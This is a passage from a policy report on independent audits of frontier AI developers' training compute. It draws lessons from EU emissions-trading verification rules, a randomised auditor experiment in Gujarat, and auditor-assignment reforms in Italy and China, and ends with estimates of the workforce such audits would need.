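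These results are barely relevant to checking compute figures. "Compute" in the paper's title means the auditor's own computing capacity, not the operations used to train the model under audit. None of the experiments involved training logs, chip inventories or site visits, and a model's internal calculations don't show how many chips were used to train it.

Goyal and colleagues' method could be more useful than their results. They write that others could extend it to documentation and logs, and the trial audits suggested for accrediting the first compute auditors would be a good place to try this. Some teams could get exported files, others a remote account, and others a remote account and a visit, all with the same planted errors. If the visiting teams found 90% of the errors and the remote teams 75%, each group would need to face at least 100 errors, perhaps ten audits with ten errors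 each, to reliably distinguish the difference from chance. The planted errors should include a few servers that never reported to the logging software, because extra logs would not reveal those.

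## Keeping auditors impartial when the client pays

An auditor who finds a problem in a developer's logs may lose next year's contract. Emissions verifiers run the same risk, because the operator of an ammonia plant, for example, chooses its verifier and normally pays it. Article 43 of the European Commission's Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR) allows this arrangement but bans most other ties between verifier and operator.

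### What Article 43 bans

A verifier may not own an operator it checks or belong to one, and the ban covers every part of the verifier's legal entity. The two companies also have a conflict of interest if they share owners, managers, staff, finances, contracts or marketing.

A firm can't verify a plant's emissions report if it helped to develop the plant's monitoring method, draft its monitoring plan or write the report, or if it builds or maintains the monitoring system. A verifier could evade this rule by moving its consultants into a sister company, so the ban also applies when a consultancy with close ties to the verifier did the work. Those ties include shared owners or managers, joint marketing, and commissions for sending each other clients.

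The verifier can't outsource the contract with the operator, the independent review or the issuing of the report. It may hire individuals for other parts of the work, but they must declare in writing that they have no conflict of interest. When it works for the same client as the year before, it must consider whether it has become too close to the client to be impartial, and act to reduce that risk.

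A lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five consecutive years may not verify it for the next three. For an airline, the break comes after six annual verifications. The count for plants began in January 2021, so a lead auditor who had verified the ammonia plant every year since then would have had to stop after 2025.

The firm can keep the same client, however. Two of its lead auditors could alternate at a plant indefinitely, with the first doing five years, the second doing three, and the first then returning. The other auditors on the team don't need a break. Rotation therefore limits how familiar one person becomes with a client, but it doesn't reduce the firm's incentive to keep the fee. Article 43 itself doesn't limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one operator, or stop an operator from replacing a verifier whose findings it disliked.

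Most of these rules would apply to compute audits with little change. A firm that set up a developer's job logging or wrote its method for counting FLOP should not audit that developer's FLOP total. The rotation rule needs thought because it assumes one verification a year. A developer that trained three large models a year could give the same lead auditor 15 audits in five years.

### The experiment in Gujarat

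The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years, with a sample of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

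The old system already had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, a stricter limit than the AVR's. Yet when other engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29% of the auditors' reports had falsely put the reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

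Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers put about half of the plants under new rules:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
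- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 in the second year), and they too reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. When Duflo and colleagues compared those firms' readings directly with the repeat measurements, the effect was smaller and less certain. Overall, the results suggest that the old system's main problem was its incentives, because many of the same auditors did better work when the client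 no longer controlled the fee.

The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Developers under a compute scheme will probably behave similarly, responding to honest audits only where they expect the regulator to act on the findings.

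In both groups, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new rules made no clear difference to that share. Better incentives improved the reports that auditors wrote but did not bring in the plants that had avoided an audit, a result that matters particularly for undeclared training runs.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them together and the sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its auditor extra. Without a decent fee, randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to do the work.

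Two findings give clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently had their readings checked also became more accurate, even at plants still under the old rules. Both clues are weaker than the main result because neither comes from a randomised comparison. A government that copied only the random draw couldn't assume it would get the 80%.

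### Assigned auditors in Italy and China

An Italian reform came closer to isolating the effect of assigning auditors. Every municipality needs an outside auditor for its budget, and until 2011 the mayor could choose one. The national government then switched to a random draw. The change reached each municipality when its auditor's three-year term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not.

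Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term, 31% lived in the municipality they audited, and about 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1% or lower. Municipalities that received a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

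The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still be reappointed. That fits the theory that auditors are lenient with clients who can rehire them. But the study measures the municipalities' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Italian auditors also advise on the budget, which a compute auditor should never do.

The reform caused less loss of knowledge than one might expect. Almost 14,000 auditors who had never worked for a municipality joined the pool, and in small municipalities, most of the improvement came from places that drew one of these newcomers. However, the summary of a later version by Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise. These findings may be compatible, because the newcomers had as much general accounting experience as the existing auditors. If so, an auditor needs to know the subject but can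 learn about the client fairly quickly.

In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee. Clients evidently value that choice.

Beijing moved in the opposite direction. In the first three years of its pilot carbon market, the city government assigned and paid the verifiers who checked companies' emissions. For 2015 emissions, companies had to choose and pay their own verifiers. Researchers found no sign that companies moved to more lenient ones, but they had only one year of free choice to study. The city had also kept a strong safeguard, in which independent experts rated every verification report and a second verifier, paid by the city, visited about a third of the companies. According to MIT News, the researchers recommend outside funding for verifiers at least in the early years, and consider government repeat checks essential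 where companies pay.

Having officials assign auditors also creates problems. In China's national carbon market, provincial governments select the verifiers. Dialogue Earth reports that they tend to prefer local firms, which can shut out better qualified firms from other provinces. It also reports that they have set aside little money for the work. In March 2022, the environment ministry disclosed negligence and fraud by four firms responsible for assessing power companies' emissions data, according to S&P Global (2022). Government selection did not prevent the fraud, though these cases don't show that it was the cause.

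Xie and Faure (2025), in *The Regulation of Third-Party Verification Entities in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Schemes*, use China's schemes to argue that verifiers themselves need regulation. Besides doubts about independence, they point to two standard economic problems. Buyers who can't tell good verifiers from bad ones may pick the cheapest (adverse selection), and a verifier whose effort nobody can see may do less than it promised (moral hazard). Taking the choice of verifier away from the client partly addresses adverse selection but does little about moral hazard.

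### A market with a dozen clients

An emissions verifier with fifty plants as clients can afford to lose one, but a compute auditor would probably have too few clients to afford losing any. If six audit firms split twelve developers evenly, a firm that did no other work would get half its income from each of its two clients.

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. A single client providing 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees often raises concern in other fields, but they doubt that auditors of frontier AI could meet such a limit with so few developers to audit. If a compute audit cost $500,000, a firm would need at least $3.3 million in total annual fees to meet a 15% limit, while a specialist with two clients would earn $1 million.

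A large consultancy would pass that test easily. But large consultancies are also the most likely to sell AI consulting, perhaps to the same developer, or to resell the developer's models. Article 43 would treat a joint marketing agreement for those models as a conflict of interest. A limit on fees would favour big firms, but a ban on consulting would rule many of them out. The best candidates might be medium-sized firms with plenty of audit work outside AI, such as emissions verifiers that had hired chip engineers.

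A developer could also use a consulting ban to avoid a strict auditor, by giving it a small consulting contract that would force it to withdraw from the audit. To prevent this, a scheme could require accredited firms to give up consulting for all large AI developers, not just their current audit clients. Some firms would leave the market as a result, but the ones that stayed would be available to audit any developer.

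Cloud companies create a conflict that the AVR doesn't address. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three rent chips to the developer they have invested in. A compute auditor would want to use the cloud company's bills as independent evidence of the developer's figures, but here the bills would come from a shareholder. Article 43 covers the verifier's own relations with the operator, not those of companies that supply evidence. The bills are still useful, because a cloud company that falsified them would also be falsifying its own accounts. But the auditor should disclose the stake in its report and check the bills against other evidence, such as the data centre's power use.

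Individual auditors may also own shares in a developer, since many people who understand frontier AI have worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would have the rest of the team disclose theirs. They admit that the details are difficult, since an auditor may hold shares indirectly through an index fund, and a former employee may be unable to sell shares in a private company at short notice.

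Other proposed safeguards are familiar from financial auditing. Payment would never depend on the result, and firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Public registers would list auditors' financial ties. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would give every auditor the same minimum access, independence and reporting duties, so that a developer couldn't look for a firm willing to accept less. AEF-1, an industry standard for AI evaluations, already requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

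Brundage and colleagues don't think these measures are enough. Even if the fee is fixed, an auditor may suspect that future work or access depends on a favourable report. They want research into other ways of paying auditors, including payment by insurers or by customers in high-stakes industries, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry, but they don't recommend one. They hoped for progress by the end of 2026.

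They find payment by insurers particularly promising because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. This argument is weaker for compute, because an insurer's losses are unlikely to depend on whether a training run took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Insurers would therefore have little reason to pay for a precise measurement.

### Three ways to choose and pay a compute auditor

| Design | Cost | Independence | Knowledge of the developer |
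|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays, under conflict rules | Lowest, but competition may push fees below the cost of proper work | Weak, because the developer can replace the auditor | Builds up for as long as the firm stays |
| Regulator assigns the auditor and sets the fee, which the developer pays | Moderate, because the fee must cover the work | Strong if the draw is random and the term fixed | Lost at the end of each term |
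| Pooled fees, with the developer still choosing | Moderate, plus the cost of running the fund | Mixed, because the developer can't bargain over the fee but can still look for a lenient firm | Builds up for as long as the firm stays |

The AVR uses the first design, which is helped in emissions trading by the fact that most verifiers have many clients. If each audit firm had only two clients, impartiality would depend much more on conflict-of-interest rules. In Gujarat, certification, rotation of firms and the threat of losing a licence did not prevent widespread false reporting. The comparison is limited, though, because a compute auditor with an international reputation may have more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat.

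If developers paid into a shared fund but still chose their auditors, an auditor would no longer worry about haggling or late payment. The larger problem would remain, because the auditor would know that the developer could pick someone else next time. A fund makes more sense when auditors are assigned at random, as in Gujarat.

The combination would be affordable. Twelve audits at $500,000 each would cost $6 million a year. If a second firm repeated a fifth of them at full price, the total would be $7.2 million, or $600,000 per developer. That is about 4% of the $14 million it would cost to rent the chips for a single run of 10^25 FLOP, and a much smaller share of what the largest developers spend.

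Repeating a fifth of the audits may not be enough. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants, and a team with 15 had a 96% chance of at least one repeat audit, given a one-in-five chance at each plant. A compute auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance each year. Repeating half of the audits would raise that to 75% and bring the cost per developer to $750,000. The second firm should run its own searches in the original logs, because a recalculation from the first firm's file would reproduce any gap in it.

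If the fund charged developers in proportion to their declared compute, they would have another reason to declare less. A levy based on revenue, or a flat charge for every developer above a certain number of chips, would avoid this.

Gujarat's flat fee doesn't fit well with the AVR's rule that contracts must allow for extra paid time. The fund could pay compute auditors a basic fee and approve extra hours when they explained what had gone wrong. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because two compute auditors could agree perfectly after trusting the same false log, whereas Gujarat's repeat measurements gave a reasonable estimate of the truth.

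The AVR also requires verifiers to be independent of the competent authority. A regulator that chose auditors by hand could weaken that independence by favouring firms that tended to find what it wanted. It could also favour local firms, as China's provinces do. A random draw run by the national accreditation body would avoid most of these problems. A developer would need the right to object to a firm with a conflict of interest, but should have to give its reasons in writing.

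The best argument for letting an auditor stay is that it already knows which of the developer's logs are unreliable and whom to ask. If the auditor were drawn by lot from six firms every year, it would change five times out of six, and about four different firms would see the developer's secrets over six years. Three-year terms without immediate reappointment, similar to Italy's, would reduce that to two and give each firm time to learn the developer's systems.

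A handover would further reduce the knowledge lost when auditors change. Under ETS2, a fuel supplier that changes verifier must give the new one the previous year's verification report. A new compute auditor could get its predecessor's report and a list of the problems the predecessor found. Some of the old knowledge would be out of date anyway, since developers replace chips and training methods far faster than an ammonia plant replaces its boilers.

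The random draw with pooled fees and repeat audits looks like the best design for compute, mainly because it is the only one of these arrangements supported by a randomised experiment. It would need a law, though, and developers that now choose their auditors would presumably resist, as Italy's larger municipalities did. Until such a law passes, a regulator could let developers keep choosing their auditors and pay for repeat audits itself, as Beijing did. Repeating half of the twelve audits at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year.

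## How well verification has worked in the EU ETS

The official evidence on the EU's emissions verifiers is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat, where repeat measurements showed how often auditors had filed false readings. Most of the EU evidence comes from reviews of how national authorities run the scheme and from yearly counts of complaints, sanctions and rejected reports. These counts are very low, which could mean that verifiers do good work or that nobody has noticed their mistakes.

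### The audit of 2008 to 2012

The most critical assessment is *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (2015), by the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and policies. The court looked mainly at the scheme's second phase, from 2008 to 2012, and found "significant weaknesses" in how the Commission and the member states had implemented the scheme.

According to Carbon Pulse, a carbon market news service, the court found that competent authorities had not checked verifiers adequately and made too few on-the-spot checks at installations. Countries also applied the monitoring and verification rules differently. Some had not sent the Commission all the reports they owed it, and the Commission had not published the annual report that the ETS Directive requires.

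These findings about supervision show that the authorities had weak grounds for believing the plants' totals were right, not that any total was wrong. The big scandals of those years don't show whether the totals were right either. VAT fraud cost governments more than €5 billion and thieves stole allowances, but these criminals exploited the trade in allowances and didn't need false emissions reports.

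Most of what the court examined also predates the common rules. The EU adopted its first Accreditation and Verification Regulation in June 2012, in time for the phase that began in 2013, and replaced it with the present AVR in 2018. In the Council of the European Union's response to the court, *Council conclusions on Special Report No 06/2015* (2015), national ministers noted that the new rules drew on experience from the second phase and predicted that they "should lead to improved implementation".

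### The first year under common rules

Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues studied the 2013/14 cycle for the Commission in *Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (2015). They interviewed competent authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers across 31 countries, and collected documents on about five plants or airlines in each.

The new rules had changed practice in about half of the countries, and many of the others already had a suitable approach. Accreditation had improved markedly. But nine countries still had no formal procedure for reviewing the emissions reports they received. Breaches of the rules were more likely where authorities were short of staff.

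The system seemed to be working well, judging by the interviews. However, Larkin and colleagues cautioned that smooth processes don't guarantee accurate figures, and they found some evidence of errors in verification. For example, some breaches of monitoring plans came up in recommendations for improving the plans, when they should have been found and resolved earlier. They called this a cause for concern and urged accreditation bodies to be particularly strict about the quality of verifiers.

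This is better evidence about procedures than about errors. The interviewees described their own work, and some were more open than others. Five cases per country are also too few to estimate how often verifiers fail. If one verified report in ten contained a material error, five cases picked at random would include no such report 59% of the time.

Eleven countries also worried that the reporting templates gave them too little information for their annual reports to the Commission. The official statistics come from those reports.

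### The statistics for 2024

The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) compiles what countries reported for 2024. Newer figures may be available, because InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026) lists a Commission report on 2025, dated 9 November 2026.

| Outcome in 2024 | Number | Countries reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers accredited for installations | 94 | 23 |
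| Complaints about verifiers | 45 | 4 |
| Non-conformities by verifiers | 50 | 5 |
| Verifiers suspended | 1 | 1 |
| Accreditations withdrawn | 0 | 0 |
| Scopes of accreditation reduced | 2 | 2 |
| Verified installation reports rejected by authorities | 37 | 4 |

The European Commission's *functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the report these tables accompany, concludes that verifiers' compliance with the AVR is high. The previous year's record was similar, with no suspensions or withdrawals and two reductions in scope.

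Few sanctions might also mean light supervision, and the national figures suggest that countries record problems differently. Denmark, Germany, Romania and Spain reported complaints but no non-conformities, while Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Ireland and Norway reported the reverse. Croatia had accredited three verifiers for installations and reported 23 non-conformities, whereas Germany had accredited 17 and reported none. France reduced a verifier's scope without reporting either a complaint or a non-conformity.

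The count of 94 verifiers also cannot be complete. Italian plants need verifiers, but Italy is not listed among the countries that accredited verifiers or those where foreign verifiers worked.

Rejected reports are more informative than sanctions, because a rejection means an authority looked at a verified report and found something wrong. Authorities rejected 37 reports from installations, equal to about 0.4% of the 8,704 installations in the scheme. They rejected 14 for non-compliance and 23 for other reasons, which the Commission doesn't specify. France made 30 of the 37 rejections. No authority rejected a verified report from an airline.

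A low number of rejections is stronger evidence that verification worked if the authority checked the reports closely. Fourteen countries told the Commission that they had analysed every installation's report in detail, and twelve of those rejected none. Sweden analysed only 5% of reports in detail, and Belgium and Bulgaria 10% each, so few or no rejections there are much weaker evidence. Authorities can also ask an operator to correct a report without formally rejecting it, and these figures would not include such corrections.

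The competent authority estimates a plant's emissions itself when the operator fails to submit a report on time or breaks the monitoring rules, or when the verifier can't confirm the report. The estimate is conservative, so that the operator doesn't gain from poor data. In 2024, authorities in 12 countries did this for 62 installations. (The Commission gives this as about 0.55% of all installations, but 62 out of 8,704 is 0.7%.) They made 87 estimates, 33 for 2024 and 54 for earlier years, so some problems evidently take more than a year to resolve.

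According to the Commission's report, operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions from power generation, manufacturing and aviation met their legal obligations on time. This is weak evidence that verification works, because an operator meets its main obligation by surrendering enough allowances for the emissions it reported. If the ammonia plant emitted 620,000 tonnes, reported 590,000 and surrendered 590,000 allowances, it would count as compliant unless someone found the error. Likewise, the authorities fined 31 installations for surrendering too few allowances to cover their reported emissions, not for measuring their emissions incorrectly.

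### Why few negative opinions prove little

The Commission's tables don't count the reports that verifiers declined to confirm as satisfactory, but the number of conservative estimates gives a rough upper limit. If authorities had already made an estimate for every report that verifiers declined to confirm, there were at most 33 such reports for 2024, or fewer than one in 250. Authorities may still make more estimates for 2024, but the true share is probably small.

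A small share is hard to interpret because the verifier issues a satisfactory opinion whether the report was right from the start, the operator corrected the errors the verifier found (as the AVR requires), or the verifier missed the errors.

Imagine three schemes, each with 10,000 reports, in which operators correct every error that the verifiers find:

| Scheme | Reports with a material error at first | Found and corrected | Missed | Negative opinions |
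|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operators, mediocre verifiers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Careless operators, good verifiers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Careless operators, poor verifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 |

All three schemes would publish the same perfect record. With careless operators, poor verifiers would leave 18 times as many wrong reports as good verifiers would. Both the good and the mediocre verifiers would leave 50 wrong reports, but the good ones would be worth far more to the public because they would prevent 950 errors instead of 50.

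The authorities' checks are some evidence against the worst of these possibilities. If 9% of verified reports contained material errors that a careful reader could spot, the twelve countries that analysed every report and rejected none would have had to miss all of those errors or correct them informally. Some countries probably did correct a few informally.

Even when an authority analyses a report in detail, it is mostly reading documents. Only 18 countries told the Commission that they compared installations' reports with other data, some of them for as few as one report in five. Eighteen countries also reported inspecting installations on site, but Germany, which has more accredited verifiers than any other country, isn't among them. The official figures therefore make it fairly unlikely that many reports contain errors visible on paper, but they are poor evidence about errors that someone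 could find only at the plant.

### Data that would tell good verifiers from lucky ones

Verifiers already hold some of the missing data. The AVR requires them to record the errors that operators corrected during the verification and mark them as resolved in their internal files. The Commission could ask every verifier for the yearly number of these corrections and their size in tonnes. The scheme with good verifiers and careless operators would then stand out, with 950 corrections. But the other two schemes would report 50 and 100, and those numbers wouldn't show that one of them had missed 900 errors.

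To count missed errors, someone has to verify a random sample of plants again. As in Gujarat, the second team should go back to the meters and fuel invoices without knowing what the first team concluded. Operators would also have to keep the draft report they gave the first verifier. Comparing the final report with that draft would show which errors the first verifier corrected, and comparing it with the repeat verification would show which errors the first verifier missed.

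The sample needn't be large. Suppose a second team checked 300 of the 8,704 installations and found material errors in the reports from six. The best estimate of the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Across the whole scheme, that would mean about 174 materially wrong reports, and plausibly from 60 to 370.

A simple random sample of the 8,704 installations would consist mostly of small plants, since 6,186 emit less than 50,000 tonnes a year and only 567 emit more than 500,000. A sample of 300 would include about 20 of the 567, too few to judge them separately. Yet a single error at one of them could involve more tonnes than a small plant emits in a decade. It would make sense to sample a larger share of the big plants and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.

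The AVR's rotation rule offers a cheaper test, because the first compulsory changes of lead auditor at plants fell in 2026. Researchers could compare plants that got a new lead auditor with similar plants that kept the old one. If the newcomers found many more errors, and especially errors going back several years, their predecessors had probably been missing them. (A newcomer might also simply ask more questions in the first year, so the age of the errors would matter more than their number.)

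Another test would be to look for suspicious clusters of figures. Countries may exclude installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year from the scheme if they apply equivalent measures to reduce emissions. An installation that exceeds this limit in any calendar year must rejoin. For 2024, 15 countries reported 621 installations excluded under this and two related exemptions, and only four installations re-entered that year because they had exceeded a threshold.

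An excluded plant that has emitted 25,300 tonnes has a strong reason to report 24,900, because the limit for exclusion is 25,000. This limit is the part of the scheme that most resembles a compute threshold. If far more plants reported between 24,000 and 25,000 tonnes than between 23,000 and 24,000, authorities should visit them to find out why. The cluster wouldn't prove that they had lied, since some may really have cut production to stay under the limit.

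### What carries over to compute

The EU's experience is good evidence that accredited private verifiers can check reports from thousands of companies. Verifiers can also work across borders. In 2024, 26 countries had at least one active foreign verifier, and six relied entirely on foreign ones. A small country with no compute audit firm of its own could also rely on foreign firms.

The EU ETS experience also supports having common rules from the start and a regulator that checks some of the auditors' work. The European Court of Auditors found the worst problems in the years before the common rules, when authorities also supervised verifiers too little. The European Commission still considers authorities' checks an important supplement to verification. Verifiers had already reviewed all 37 of the rejected reports, although the Commission doesn't say what opinion they gave on each one.

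The low rate of rejected reports is much weaker support for trusting compute figures, because emissions are easier to check. Only 274 installations, or 3.2%, use instruments that measure their emissions continuously. Most of the others calculate emissions from the fuels and materials they use. Gas suppliers have their own records of deliveries, and burning a given amount of gas produces a nearly fixed quantity of carbon dioxide.

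The nearest equivalent for a developer that owns its chips is the electricity bill. The electricity company has a strong incentive to measure accurately, but the same amount of electricity can correspond to very different amounts of training compute. At 20% utilisation, a cluster performs a third as many operations as at 60%, but its power use doesn't fall by nearly as much. An auditor would still need the developer's own logs to determine the utilisation.

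There would also be far fewer compute audits than EU ETS reports, so it would take longer to measure how often auditors miss errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of verified reports contain a missed material error, a regulator would need to repeat 59 randomly chosen checks and find no such error. The EU could do that in a single season by revisiting fewer than 1% of its installations. With twelve compute audits a year, it would take nearly five years if a second firm repeated every audit, and about ten if it repeated half. Chips, training methods and perhaps most of the auditors would have changed by then, so the result would not describe current audits.

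A clean record over a few years would therefore be weak evidence that compute audits are reliable. If 2% of audits missed a material error, 60 audits in a row would still have about a 30% chance of containing no such failure. A compute scheme would have to rely more on trial audits with planted errors.

The EU figures also come from a scheme in which verifiers normally visit the plant. In 2024, authorities approved virtual visits at only 27 installations, under the rule for exceptional circumstances. Some simple or remote plants get no visit at all, but a regulator can't use the official statistics to judge how well verification would work if auditors never entered a data centre.

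All of these figures cover only operators that the authorities already knew about. Others can be hard to find, even in an industry as closely watched as aviation. Larkin and colleagues reported that authorities had trouble identifying new aircraft operators because the Commission's list, which Eurocontrol compiled from its data, was incomplete. The authorities also often struggled to contact private operators and smaller commercial ones. Undeclared training runs would probably be harder to find than aircraft.

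A compute scheme could at least avoid the EU's difficulty in telling reports that were corrected from reports that were accurate from the start. For each audit, it could publish the total that the developer first gave the auditor, the final total and the reason for any change. These figures would reveal less than a parameter count or a training log. Twelve audits a year wouldn't produce a reliable error rate, but outsiders could see whether the auditors had ever changed a developer's number.

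## Whether a qualified workforce could exist

The twelve compute audits a year assumed so far are enough for one per large developer. Auditing every model separately would take more people, but probably dozens rather than thousands.

### How many models there are to audit

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Another 22 models probably took less, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they had reached 10^25.

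Those 22 would need auditors too, because claims to be below the threshold are the ones most worth checking. Outsiders can't settle such cases. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores, and in its own trials these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

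*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. There were 33 in mid-2025, so the forecast implies an average of 20 to 78 new models a year. Far fewer would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The lower end of the 2027 range now looks more likely, since Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP.

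Suppose, then, that a European scheme had to audit 40 models a year, and that each audit took 60 person-days, for example four people working for three weeks. That makes 2,400 days, or 12 full-time people at 200 working days a year. Nobody has measured how long a compute audit takes, so both inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two:

| Audits a year | 30 days each | 60 days each | 120 days each |
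|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 people | 6 people | 12 people |
| 40 | 6 people | 12 people | 24 people |
| 80 | 12 people | 24 people | 48 people |

Repeating half of the audits to check the first auditors would add 50% to each figure. Later training would also add work, because each round of post-training adds to the legal total, even though Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one. If each of the 40 models needed two updates a year, at ten days each, the scheme would need four more people.

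The averages also understate peak demand. If a regulator wanted each audit finished within the two weeks that the AI Act allows for notification, each would need six people working at once. If five developers finished a run in the same two weeks, their audits would need 30 people.

If an emissions verification takes ten days on average (another assumption), verifying the 8,704 installations in the EU ETS each year takes about 435 full-time people. That is 36 times the central estimate for auditing compute.

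### Smaller models and other data centres

A scheme could cover far more models without needing many more people if it checked the small ones lightly. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. Even if developers released that many every year, comparing each model's claimed compute with a rental bill would take only about eight people, at five days per model. Full 60-day audits of all of them would take 97 people.

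Looking for undeclared runs could be the larger job. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so auditors who visited only those developers' clusters would miss most of the chips that could be used to train a model. A scheme that spent 40 days a year on each of 300 large data centres would need 60 people, five times as many as the 40 model audits would need. Most of them would be counting servers and comparing power bills with job records. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow, perhaps by a lot within a few years, which would shrink the part of the job outside their clusters.

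Even the widest version is small for a profession. If every firm needed two people qualified to lead an audit, as verifiers do under the AVR, six competing firms would need at least twelve, however little work there was. At the low end of the table, most of these people would spend most of the year on other work. Firms would have to train them for a speciality that occupied them for a few weeks at a time, and they would get little practice.

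### Where the auditors could come from

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes his view that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, and cannot audit a role it has no expertise in. For a whole AI company, that would mean dozens of specialities. A compute audit involves fewer roles: the people who run the cluster, those who write the training software, and those who decide which jobs go into the final model.

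No existing group covers all of those roles and also knows how to audit.

| Group | What it would bring | What it lacks | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions verifiers | Data auditing, sampling, experience of being accredited | Knowledge of chips and training | Few ties to AI developers |
| IT and financial auditors | Testing of controls, including who can edit a log | Knowledge of what training jobs do | Consulting for the same developers |
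| Data centre and supercomputing engineers | Schedulers, utilisation, power use | Auditing methods | Employers that sell chips or computing time |
| Benchmark auditors | Checking hardware performance against fixed rules | Practice in looking for hidden work | Fees from hardware makers |
| AI evaluation institutes | Knowledge of developers and post-training | Experience with cluster records | Reliance on developers for access |
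| Former AI company staff | Nearly all the technical knowledge | Auditing methods | Shares and friends at the old employer |

Benchmark auditors are the least obvious group. The Transaction Processing Performance Council, an industry body that publishes speed records for database systems, uses certified auditors to check companies' results. These auditors confirm that a machine performed a stated amount of work under stated rules, which is close to half of a compute audit. But a benchmark has a known beginning and end, and the company wants the auditor to see it, so benchmark auditors would have to learn to look for work a company would rather not show them.

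The evaluation institutes have the most recent experience inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* gives some idea of how many organisations are active, though not a full count. After a public call, the AI Office selected 20 organisations with experience of evaluating general-purpose models to discuss what external evaluators should have to know, and experts from 19 of them took part in the workshop in July 2026. These organisations specialise in testing what models can do, for example whether a model could help with a cyberattack, so a skilled evaluator may never have worked with scheduler logs.

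Public supercomputing centres look more promising for the technical half of the job. Germany's Jülich research centre, for example, runs a machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its engineers deal with crashed jobs, misleading utilisation figures and incomplete logs every week, and their pay doesn't depend on any AI developer. They would still need to learn to plan an audit and defend an opinion. An emissions verifier or IT auditor could lead that part while they learned, if the scheme relaxed the AVR's rule on lead auditors for its first year or two.

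Desai points to a similar pairing already on the market, a joint product announced by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. It combines the accountants' usual examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of the company's agents. It doesn't cover training compute, but it suggests that accountants and engineers can divide an audit between them.

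### Certificates and who sells them

Anyone hiring compute auditors will find plenty of people with certificates in AI auditing. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023), a Carleton University paper, reported that by 2023 ForHumanity and BABL, two organisations that promote AI auditing, had already certified individuals. No accreditation body had accredited those certificates, and neither organisation had based them on international AI standards. The International Association of Privacy Professionals was about to launch a certificate in AI governance whose syllabus included auditing. In December 2023, BABL, ForHumanity, the audit firm Eticas and others founded an association of algorithmic auditors, which planned another certificate. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, has since added its own certificate.

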